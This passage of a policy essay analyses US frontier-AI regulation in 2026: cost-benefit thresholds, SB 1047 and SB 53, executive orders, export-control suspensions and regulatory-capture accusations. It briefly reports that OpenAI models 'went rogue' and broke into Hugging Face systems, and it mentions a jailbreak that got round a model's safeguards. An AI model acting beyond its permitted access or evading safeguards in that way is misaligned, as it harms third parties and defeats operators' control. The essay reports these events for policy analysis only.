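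The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* argues that existing law is enough, and would punish people who use AI to hack, steal or defraud while leaving lawful developers alone. Criminal law does not suit cases in which a model causes damage that nobody ordered, because prosecutors have no one with bad intentions to charge. Lawsuits can cover accidents, but only up to what the defendant owns. If a company worth $50 billion causes $200 billion of harm, its shareholders lose at most $50 billion, so the company has a financial reason to consider only a quarter of the damage when deciding how careful to be. Compulsory insurance would narrow that gap, but it would also be a rule made before any harm.

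The best-known argument about emergency powers is the economic historian Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which holds that governments grow during wars and depressions and afterwards shrink only part of the way back. The Defense Production Act fits this pattern. Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War, and 73 years later Biden used it to make AI developers report on their training. Trump ended that reporting duty within 15 months, but the 1950 law remained available to later presidents, so the powers Congress grants may last longer than any one president's use of them.

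### How probable a harm must be

Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a disaster that costs $200 billion. The rule breaks even when the yearly probability of the disaster is

*p* = *C* / (*f* × *L*)

where *C* is the yearly cost of the rule, *L* is the loss from the disaster and *f* is the share of that loss the rule prevents. If the rule prevents all of it, *p* is 1/200, or 0.5%. Changing the assumptions moves the answer a long way:

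| Assumption | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|
| The rule prevents the whole loss | 0.5% |
| The rule prevents half the loss | 1% |
| The rule prevents the whole loss but also delays products worth $4 billion a year | 2.5% |
| The rule prevents 5% of the loss | 10% |
| The danger ends after 5 years, but the rule stays for 20 | 2% |

A yearly chance of 0.5% is far from "highly probable", although it adds up to about 5% over ten years. Thierer's first condition would therefore exclude rules that are worth having. But his other premises also affect the calculation. Blocked benefits raise *C*. Hayek's argument lowers *f*, because an official who doesn't know where the danger lies may write a rule that misses it. If the threat of lawsuits already prevents half the loss, the rule can prevent only the other half. If Higgs is right, society pays for 20 years to get 5 years of protection,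 as the last row shows.

The result changes again if the harm is irreversible, because trial and error works when people can stop an error once they notice it. Suppose a harm costs $20 billion for every year it lasts, and a rule costing $1 billion a year would prevent it. If people can undo the harm after one year, the rule breaks even at a probability of 5%. If they can never undo it, the total loss at a 5% annual discount rate is $400 billion in today's terms, and the rule breaks even at 0.25%.

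The formula fails altogether for human extinction. If *L* has no upper limit, any probability above zero justifies any rule, however burdensome, which hardly anyone would accept. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a medicine.

In practice nobody knows the probability. Suppose an official thinks the yearly chance of the $200 billion disaster is either 0.01% or 2%, and can't tell which. A rule that prevents the whole loss is worth having once she gives the higher figure about a 25% weight. So to reject the rule, she has to be fairly confident that the danger is small, not just unconvinced that it is large. A libertarian can fairly answer that somebody made up the 2%, and that people who are allowed to make up probabilities can justify anything. This objection is a good reason to start with rules that produce evidence, such as tests and incident reports,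 which also tend to cost less than rules that stop releases.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature tried to regulate frontier models before any of them had caused a disaster. SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train, plus some expensive modified versions. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from biological weapons and damage of at least $500 million, whether by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model acting largely on its own.

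SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to be able to turn off models under their control, and the state attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. No official would have had to approve a release, so the bill was not a licensing scheme. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

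The libertarian objection is much stronger for the smallest harms the bill covered than for the largest. If compliance had cost the industry $100 million a year (an invented figure), preventing a $500 million harm would have justified that cost only if the harm had at least a 20% chance of happening each year. For a $200 billion harm, a 0.05% chance would have been enough.

Thierer considered the bill one of the worst of the hundreds then before state legislatures. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress, so the opposition was not mainly libertarian or even Republican. The bill's supporters included Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047* (2024), a press release from three advocacy groups that also supported the bill, called the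 veto a setback for responsible AI development.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, a letter to the state senate, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), a Democrat, objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whatever the setting. He did not argue for permissionless innovation, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

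Newsom's worry about small models looks less important two years later, because the models that alarmed Washington in 2026 came from the biggest developers. He had also changed his approach by September 2025, when he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but leaves out the shutdown and audit requirements. The vetoed bill's history counts against the premise that legislators cannot foresee harms, because in 2024 California's legislators named both cyberattacks and models acting on their own. Whether they chose the right remedy is harder to judge, because the veto kept it from being tested.

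### The turn to government review in 2026

Until spring 2026, Trump's officials talked much as Thierer does. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, he said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Claude Mythos Preview changed the administration's mind, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 120 companies instead of 50, and the National Security Agency used it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models early.

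Some officials wanted to go much further. According to Lawfare, Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, called for developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must. Free-market writers objected. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argued that compulsory vetting would probably do little for security and considerable damage to innovation and competition. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) also compared AI with drugs, but as a warning, blaming the Food and Drug Administration for holding back promising medicines.

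The opponents of vetting initially prevailed. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Lawfare judged the abandoned draft about as mild as a serious response to the risk could be.

The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was narrower still. It set up voluntary early access and disclaimed any licensing. It also directed officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, help developers choose "trusted partners" for early access, and create a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It relied on existing law to deal with criminals who use AI, and directed the attorney general to prioritize cases of identity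 fraud, computer crime and wire fraud.

Libertarians gave the order a cautious welcome. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute praised the rejection of licensing but saw hints of a growing government role in choosing the partners. The International Center for Law and Economics paper *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* quoted a scholar's warning that voluntary systems can harden over time, especially when the standards are classified. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded instead that the administration still had little appetite for regulating AI. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority.

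But he already had statutes that could stop a model. On 12 June the government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the letter concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

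The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). Fable 5 returned gradually, while Mythos 5 was at first cleared only for American organizations, as MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

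OpenAI's models "went rogue" in the July attack on Hugging Face, according to *AI models are escaping their cages* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), so loss of control was no longer purely speculative. The incident also exposed a gap in the argument from existing law, because the computer-crime statute that Trump's order invokes punishes people who break in intentionally. But the attack was far smaller than a $200 billion disaster, and it doesn't show how likely such a disaster is. A libertarian could even call it an example of trial and error, since OpenAI disclosed what had happened and others could learn from it, though that reply depends on the next error also being small enough to survive.

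Some Republicans were unwilling to rely on that. Within days, Nathaniel Moran of Texas joined Lieu, a California Democrat, in sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models the department considers too dangerous. SB 1047 had required companies to have an off switch, but this bill would also let federal officials order them to use it.

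### "A licensing system in disguise"

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the fullest case against the government's conduct that summer. Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that the voluntary system had become "a licensing system in disguise", with fewer protections than an open licensing system. A drug regulator decides on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and a process set up by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals, but Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get its models back.

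He concluded that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic's case suggests the problem is worse, because cooperating did not protect the company. Anthropic says it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before the launch.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made much the same argument in June, and added that the administration did not seem to know what a company would have to do to get approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, worried that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, including over speech. The liberal Center for American Progress also described the system as de facto licensing, so the complaint does not depend on libertarian premises.

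This criticism is better supported than the claim that AI's dangers are speculative. The government promised a voluntary system on 2 June and forced a model off the market ten days later. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek wrote that government should act by "rules fixed and announced beforehand", so that people can plan around them. That principle explains what was wrong with the government's action more precisely than his argument about knowledge does. A safety standard that applied before any harm could still meet that test, but only if it were published.

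Londoño ended by asking Congress for a statute with clear limits that covers only significant risks and is subject to outside checks. This is a concession for a libertarian, because such a law would regulate before a catastrophe. It also brings him close to Anthropic, which protested the June ban but repeated that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. They still disagree about the power to block releases, because Londoño considers mandatory pre-approval deeply flawed even when Congress designs it.

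### Federal policy since August

The administration finished its testing framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. The threshold for coverage is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Axios, in *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. They said it doesn't clearly define either term and exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Supporters of permissionless innovation might welcome that exemption, but it covers the releases that are hardest to reverse, because a developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it.

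In August, *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) objected to the framework's secrecy, and the Cato Institute warned that outsiders would have to take the word of the White House and the companies for what happened. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September the White House issued another executive order, on "super intelligence", alongside the companies' accord, Robles reported. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

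As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires frontier developers to test their models or get permission before releasing them. The system is officially voluntary, but the government has shown that it can use export controls to take a model off the market. The Congress that meets in January will probably investigate AI companies more closely. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. Many members of the new Congress want strict rules, but Londoño sees the threat of Trump's veto as a chance for a light-touch law that addresses the main concerns (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

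## Whether safety rules protect the largest companies from competition

A light-touch law can still favour the companies that helped to write it. Some conservatives accuse Anthropic and others of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. This objection differs from the libertarian one about unproven harm because even a rule against a real danger can keep competitors out of a market.

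### What regulatory capture means

The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his 1971 article never used the phrase. In that article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his view, industries want to use the state's power to coerce, usually to control who may compete with them. A cash subsidy is less attractive because it draws in newcomers who take a share.

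His examples came mostly from transport. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since Congress created it in 1938. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railway.

Stigler admitted that some regulation does hurt the industry, but thought such cases exceptional. Critics, including one writing in ProMarket, think he overstated his claim with the words "as a rule." Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, later offered a milder version, which Conversable Economist (2022) summarized. Peltzman pointed to drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, which aimed at safety but imposed high costs that established firms could bear more easily than small ones. On this view, a rule can both make people safer and weaken competition,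 which seems the more useful starting point for AI.

Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how such rules find supporters. Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers supported the same laws because they sold liquor illegally and wanted their legal competitors closed. Yandle argued that a carefully designed regulation can protect an industry from competition while the public believes it serves only the public interest.

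Under either theory, lobbying for a rule becomes capture only if the rule ends up serving the company at the public's expense. A company can also sincerely support a rule it profits from. Seat belt manufacturers profit when a government makes seat belts compulsory, but the belts still save lives. So showing that Anthropic would gain from a law, or even that it wants to gain, doesn't settle whether the law is bad. That also depends on how the law affects rivals and the public.

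### The accusation from 2023 to 2026

Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in June 2023, a few weeks after Sam Altman asked the Senate to introduce licensing. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the Baptists were people who truly believed that AI might destroy humanity. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-up and open-source competition. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win such campaigns. He also had a financial interest, since his firm invests in start-ups that a cartel would exclude. However, the firm has also held shares in OpenAI.

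In late 2024 he made a more specific allegation, saying in podcast interviews that Biden officials had told him that spring not to bother funding AI start-ups. According to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy site, he claimed that the administration planned to limit the industry to two or three companies under tight federal control. Former Biden officials dispute this account.

Their published policies also count against Andreessen's account. Biden's 2023 order told agencies to promote competition in AI. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in January 2024 into the investments that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made in OpenAI and Anthropic. That July, a Commerce Department agency recommended against restricting open models, at least for now. An official may still have said in private what Andreessen remembers, perhaps as a prediction about the effects of computing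 costs. But without notes or a named speaker, his story is weak evidence of a plan.

Vice President JD Vance made this suspicion official policy at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the people or the incumbent. He also argued that restricting AI's development now would unfairly benefit companies already in the market. His question is a sensible one to ask about any rule, but he didn't name a company or a bill, so it is unclear from the speech which rules would fail his test.

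That October, David Sacks accused Anthropic on X of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described AI as "something grown" that its makers do not fully understand. Sacks also blamed the company for the wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, disagreed about the motive. Drawing on long experience of corporate spin, Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it".

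Amodei responded a week later with a statement that endorsed Vance's recent remarks on maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its harms. He pointed out that the California law Anthropic supported exempted smaller companies, and that hurting start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its customers. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", although Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman's firm had invested in the company.

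By March 2026, Sacks allowed that Anthropic might have ideological reasons for wanting what he called a "permissioning regime" for chips and models. He still considered it a form of capture because it would help big companies and keep newcomers out. This is a better argument than his October one about Amodei's motives, which nobody can inspect, because economists can measure how a rule affects new companies.

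They argued again in August, after the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this complete nonsense. Amodei replied on X that Silicon Valley libertarians see all regulation as regulatory capture, that other people see it as a check on corporate power, and that which view is right depends on the regulation. He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage.

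Sacks answered that any AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", with models waiting in long lines for approval as Americans do for driving licences at state offices. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. Kahn conceded that large chains probably find compliance easier, but argued that the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison is fair for cheap, routine inspections, but less so for a regulator who can hold back a company's only product.

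After the chief executives' September appeals, the accusation became common among congressional Republicans. Ted Cruz told Raw Story he had seen an awful lot of apparent "rent-seeking by giant companies" (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026). Rent-seeking is economists' term for using politics to get income a company hasn't earned by producing something. Senator Rick Scott said people who asked him for regulation when he was governor of Florida really meant they didn't want competition. Representative Brad Knott of North Carolina told Fox News he was very skeptical of big businesses that want government to suppress their rivals (Prior, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*, 2026).

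While Democrats still ran the Senate, Cruz had warned of a "Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. But he does not oppose every rule. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he was helping with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar's bill.

The accusation that a safety law protects the largest companies from competition holds only if those companies want the law, it burdens them less than it burdens their rivals, and it improves safety too little to justify that difference.

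### Which companies wanted the rules

Until September 2026 the largest technology companies mostly fought AI safety regulation or tried to weaken it.

| Measure | Wanted the rules | Opposed or tried to weaken them |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Elon Musk; Anthropic, hesitantly, after amendments | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Federal pause on state AI laws, 2025 | Anthropic, which opposed the pause | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose lobbyists supported it |
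| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, which asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI, by the time the governor signed it | Andreessen Horowitz, through the political fund Leading the Future |

Nolan reported that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back SB 53. Anthropic also supported Illinois's SB 315. The four companies' lobbyists were urging the Senate to pass the pause, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Common Dreams. Those companies spent nearly $19 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2025, on all subjects, not only AI. Bolt (2026) reported in *America's Biggest Tech Companies Just Asked Washington, DC* that leading American AI firms were still asking Washington for a free and competitive market in August 2026.

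If support from giant companies is a reason to distrust a policy, it is also a reason to distrust Cruz's own "light-touch" approach. When he proposed it in September 2025, companies including Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft embraced it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025).

A critic could reply that the companies need not agree, and that only the leaders gain from keeping others out. *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by Jon Decker of the free-market group American Commitment, says that a new industry usually opposes regulation at first, but that some of its companies then grow large, discover that rules can protect them, and "pull the ladder up".

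Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI followed that pattern. Amodei asked the Senate for testing and auditing in July 2023, when Anthropic was two years old and its revenue was a tiny fraction of the $65 billion a year that Kahn reported in August 2026. OpenAI asked for licensing early and backed away from the idea as the company grew. It returned to the subject in 2026 after an attack by its own models, which explains the return at least as well as a sudden interest in keeping out competitors would.

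Decker also lists export controls on chips among the rules that would hold back Anthropic's competitors. The controls reduce Nvidia's sales and slow Chinese laboratories, but it is hard to see how they hurt American start-ups, which might even find chips easier to buy.

The best-known research on capture in American AI policy is mainly about companies blocking or weakening regulation, rather than using it to limit competition. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences regulation and what a captured policy would look like. The experts worried mostly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence what policymakers pay attention to, and 13 described direct advocacy.

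The study's seventeen interviews can show how capture might work, but not how often it happens. Experts on AI policy may also be more likely than the average economist to favour regulation. Still, the study shows that the conservative argument is incomplete. Sacks and Cruz apply the theory of capture almost entirely to strict rules, but a company can capture policy just as well by getting a weak rule or by getting Congress to cancel the states' rules.

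### Who bears the cost

Costs that are the same for every company hurt small companies most. The table assumes a law that requires every AI developer to spend $2 million a year on lawyers, safety staff and reports. The last column adds an exemption for companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less.

| Annual revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
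| $5 million | 40% | 0 |
| $50 million | 4% | 0 |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0 |
| $65 billion | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Without an exemption, the start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend 100 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the company with $500 million. The start-up would probably close or sell itself to a larger rival. Sacks and Andreessen describe this situation, and their arithmetic is correct.

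The state laws that Anthropic supported look much more like the last column. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only those with revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses the $500 million figure. It requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California usually allows, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

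With a revenue threshold of $500 million, a $2 million cost is at most 0.4% of a covered company's revenue. The threshold slightly penalizes growth, because a company that crosses it takes on the whole $2 million at once. If the company keeps 10 cents of each dollar it earns, it needs another $20 million in revenue to make up the loss. That is 4% growth, a small increase for most frontier developers.

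Such exemptions are consistent with Stigler's finding that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market, so regulation tends to treat them generously. When the federal government first set quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest got only 3.8%. People who cite Stigler against AI laws tend to leave out this finding.

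But the exemptions have gaps. In California, a developer with little revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a report when it releases the model and report critical incidents. A well-funded start-up could be in this position before it has sold anything. Revenue is a misleading measure for such a company, though, because if it spent $100 million on training, even the full $2 million would add only 2% to that bill. The cost of computing power keeps out far more newcomers than the cost of compliance.

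A threshold based on computing power also becomes less selective as chips improve. If the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 will cost about $17 million in 2029, and many more companies will be able to afford it. California's legislature anticipated this by requiring a state agency to review the definitions every year, though legislators would still have to act on the agency's advice.

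The best measurements of how regulation affects small technology companies come from studies of Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in Europe and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell by about 18% and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40%. The comparison controls for influences that affected both places equally, but not for other changes that occurred only in Europe that year. The study also covered only the first months after the law took effect.

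*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) also found that the largest companies gained ground. It tracked the outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors and the vendor market was 17% more concentrated. By the end of 2018, the number of vendors had returned to its earlier level.

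These studies support the general claim that costly rules can hurt young companies and help big ones. They are poor evidence against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because the privacy law applies to companies of almost every size that handle Europeans' personal data. A better American comparison would be differing state laws on AI in hiring, lending and housing. The American Innovators Network, a start-up group, said in 2025 that the "patchwork" had become "a complete barrier to entry for startups", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. That may well be true for a ten-person company that sells hiring software in 20 states, but such a company does not train frontier models, so the laws on catastrophic risk would not apply to it.

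Sacks's objection is stronger against Amodei's June 2026 testing plan, which selects models by computing power and would let the government block a release. If a test took three months, a start-up with $30 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month would use up half its cash while it waited, but Anthropic could go on selling its older models. Delay would also hurt developers of open models more if testers were stricter with them. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room" for open models, but small companies could benefit only if computing power were cheap and testing quick. Exempting companies with little revenue would protect the start-up, but it would also leave the public exposed to a dangerous model from a company with no sales.

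### Whether the rules improve safety

There is little evidence on whether these laws improve safety. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. Nobody can measure whether the laws prevent catastrophes, because none of the size they address has happened.

The text of SB 53 gives critics some support. Each large developer writes its own safety plan, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar plans voluntarily before the law existed. Requiring such plans therefore adds little expense for these companies and may change little. The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, so an episode like the July attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody physically, would not clearly qualify on that ground.

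Unlike voluntary plans, the law can fine a company that abandons its plan, and it protects employees who report dangers. It also requires companies that had published little to publish as much as the others. A large developer that was already careful gains when the law makes a careless rival catch up, but the public gains too. Yandle's coalition of Baptists and bootleggers may be harmless in this case, since the safety advocates get what they wanted and the careful developer profits because its rival loses an unfair advantage.

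The capture argument against these three state laws is weak, because the laws are mild and exempt the small companies they are said to harm. The worry that large companies got laws too weak to affect them is more plausible, but it supports stricter rules for those companies, which Sacks does not want.

### Audits overseen by government

In 2026 Dean Ball, who had worked in Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who had worked in Biden's, proposed a stronger federal rule in the *New York Times*. They wanted Congress to require audits of AI developers' safety claims and processes by independent expert bodies "overseen by the government".

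Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a commentary in a right-wing newsletter, called this capture disguised as bipartisan wisdom. It noted that Buchanan is an outside adviser to Anthropic, as the *Times* disclosed, and that the op-ed relied on Anthropic's own description of what Claude Mythos could do. Its conclusion that the op-ed was really a corporate memo goes too far. Buchanan's role is a good reason to check his evidence, but Ball had no such role and had been a prominent critic of SB 1047. The National Security Agency's use of Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products also suggests that the model's abilities were more than marketing.

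Dossier's familiar argument about costs is that a seven-person start-up in Austin could not afford audits that would be a negligible expense for Google. Ball and Buchanan could answer this with a size threshold like the one in Illinois, which limits the audit duty to large frontier developers.

Its argument about staffing is harder to answer. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and most of them work or used to work for the companies, or belong to institutions the companies fund. Auditors with these ties might treat the leading companies' methods as correct and fail a competitor that works differently but is no more dangerous. Economists call this influence cultural capture, and seven of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described a version of it.

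Letting AI companies choose and pay their own auditors creates another problem, because they could shop for lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The government could instead assign auditors, pay them from a fee on large developers, and bar them for some years from taking jobs with companies they have inspected. These measures would not remove the shared outlook, but auditors would profit less from it. They would also require more government involvement, which many of the critics oppose for other reasons.

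### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and been circulating in Congress. An AI company drafting a law on AI companies is an obvious starting point for the argument that regulation serves the companies it regulates. But companies and advocacy groups often give legislators draft text, so the argument depends on the bill's content.

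The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the bill would let organizations evaluate models without a licence and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

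This is nearly the opposite of the regime Sacks had warned about. A developer would not have to wait for permission, and the government would have to be the one to go to court. Start-ups would benefit from this as much as Anthropic would. The open market for evaluators would make it harder for a few bodies close to Anthropic to control the field, but easier for a company to find a friendly evaluator.

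The draft was also milder than the testing plan that Amodei had published in June. Anthropic may have wanted a draft that could pass a Republican Congress and survive Trump's veto. It may also have preferred lighter supervision once it worked out the details. Either way, the draft fits the worry of Wei's experts that companies will get weak rules much better than it fits the worry that rules will protect them from competition. Other companies are trying to influence the same laws. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, reported in April that Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, were spending money on politics.

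### Profit or bankruptcy

Trump suggested in September that regulation would bankrupt the companies if strongly applied, while Cruz and Sacks think it would make them richer. Both claims could be true, but only of different rules. A reporting duty that costs $2 million would not bankrupt a company with $65 billion in revenue, but a two-year ban on releasing new models might ruin one that has borrowed heavily to build data centres. Most critics object to "regulation" without saying which rule they mean, which lets them attack a reporting duty by citing the harm a ban would do.

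Trump's phrase "if strongly applied" also raises the possibility that the companies want rules that look ruinous because they expect friendly officials to go easy on them and hard on their rivals. That strategy would fit Stigler's theory of regulation. But Anthropic seems unlikely to count on friendly officials, because the government had forced its models off the market in June. And if the danger is lenient treatment for favoured companies, published rules with firm thresholds are safer than the case-by-case decisions that Trump prefers.

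Writers on the left have suggested that AI companies could have a financial motive to support regulation even if it didn't keep out new competitors. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the real reason Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown could be how fast they are spending investors' money. Suppose two companies each spend $20 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with each other. If a law limited both to $10 billion, each would save $10 billion and neither would fall behind. Customers would get slower improvements in return for whatever safety the limit brought.

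This version of the charge is more serious than the one about compliance costs, because the saving grows with the size of the company. It also contradicts Trump's version, since the limit would rescue the companies' finances. The weakness of the charge is that a limit on the most advanced models gives companies that are behind time to catch up. Anthropic would be giving away part of its lead, which a company that wanted to shut out competitors would not normally do. A law could prevent the catching up by limiting how fast each company may improve, wherever it starts. Whether a pacing law protects the leaders therefore depends first on whether it limits the level of capability or the rate of growth.

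OpenAI has already borne some of the burden of slowing down. According to Kahn, it paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that it also paused training of its most capable models in September. The pauses do not prove that OpenAI's concern for the public is sincere, since a company whose models have broken into other people's computers has legal reasons to be careful, but they did not stop any start-up from training a model.

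## Whether safety rules lead to government censorship

Safety regulation could keep out competitors, and conservatives suspect it could also let officials control what AI systems say. Many people now ask chatbots the questions they used to type into a search engine, and a chatbot usually gives one answer instead of a page of links. An official who could influence that answer would have considerable power over public opinion.

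### Five things called censorship

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so it matters who decides to restrict a model's output. Critics of AI rules use "censorship" for at least five practices.

| Practice | Example | Does the state take part? |
|---|---|---|
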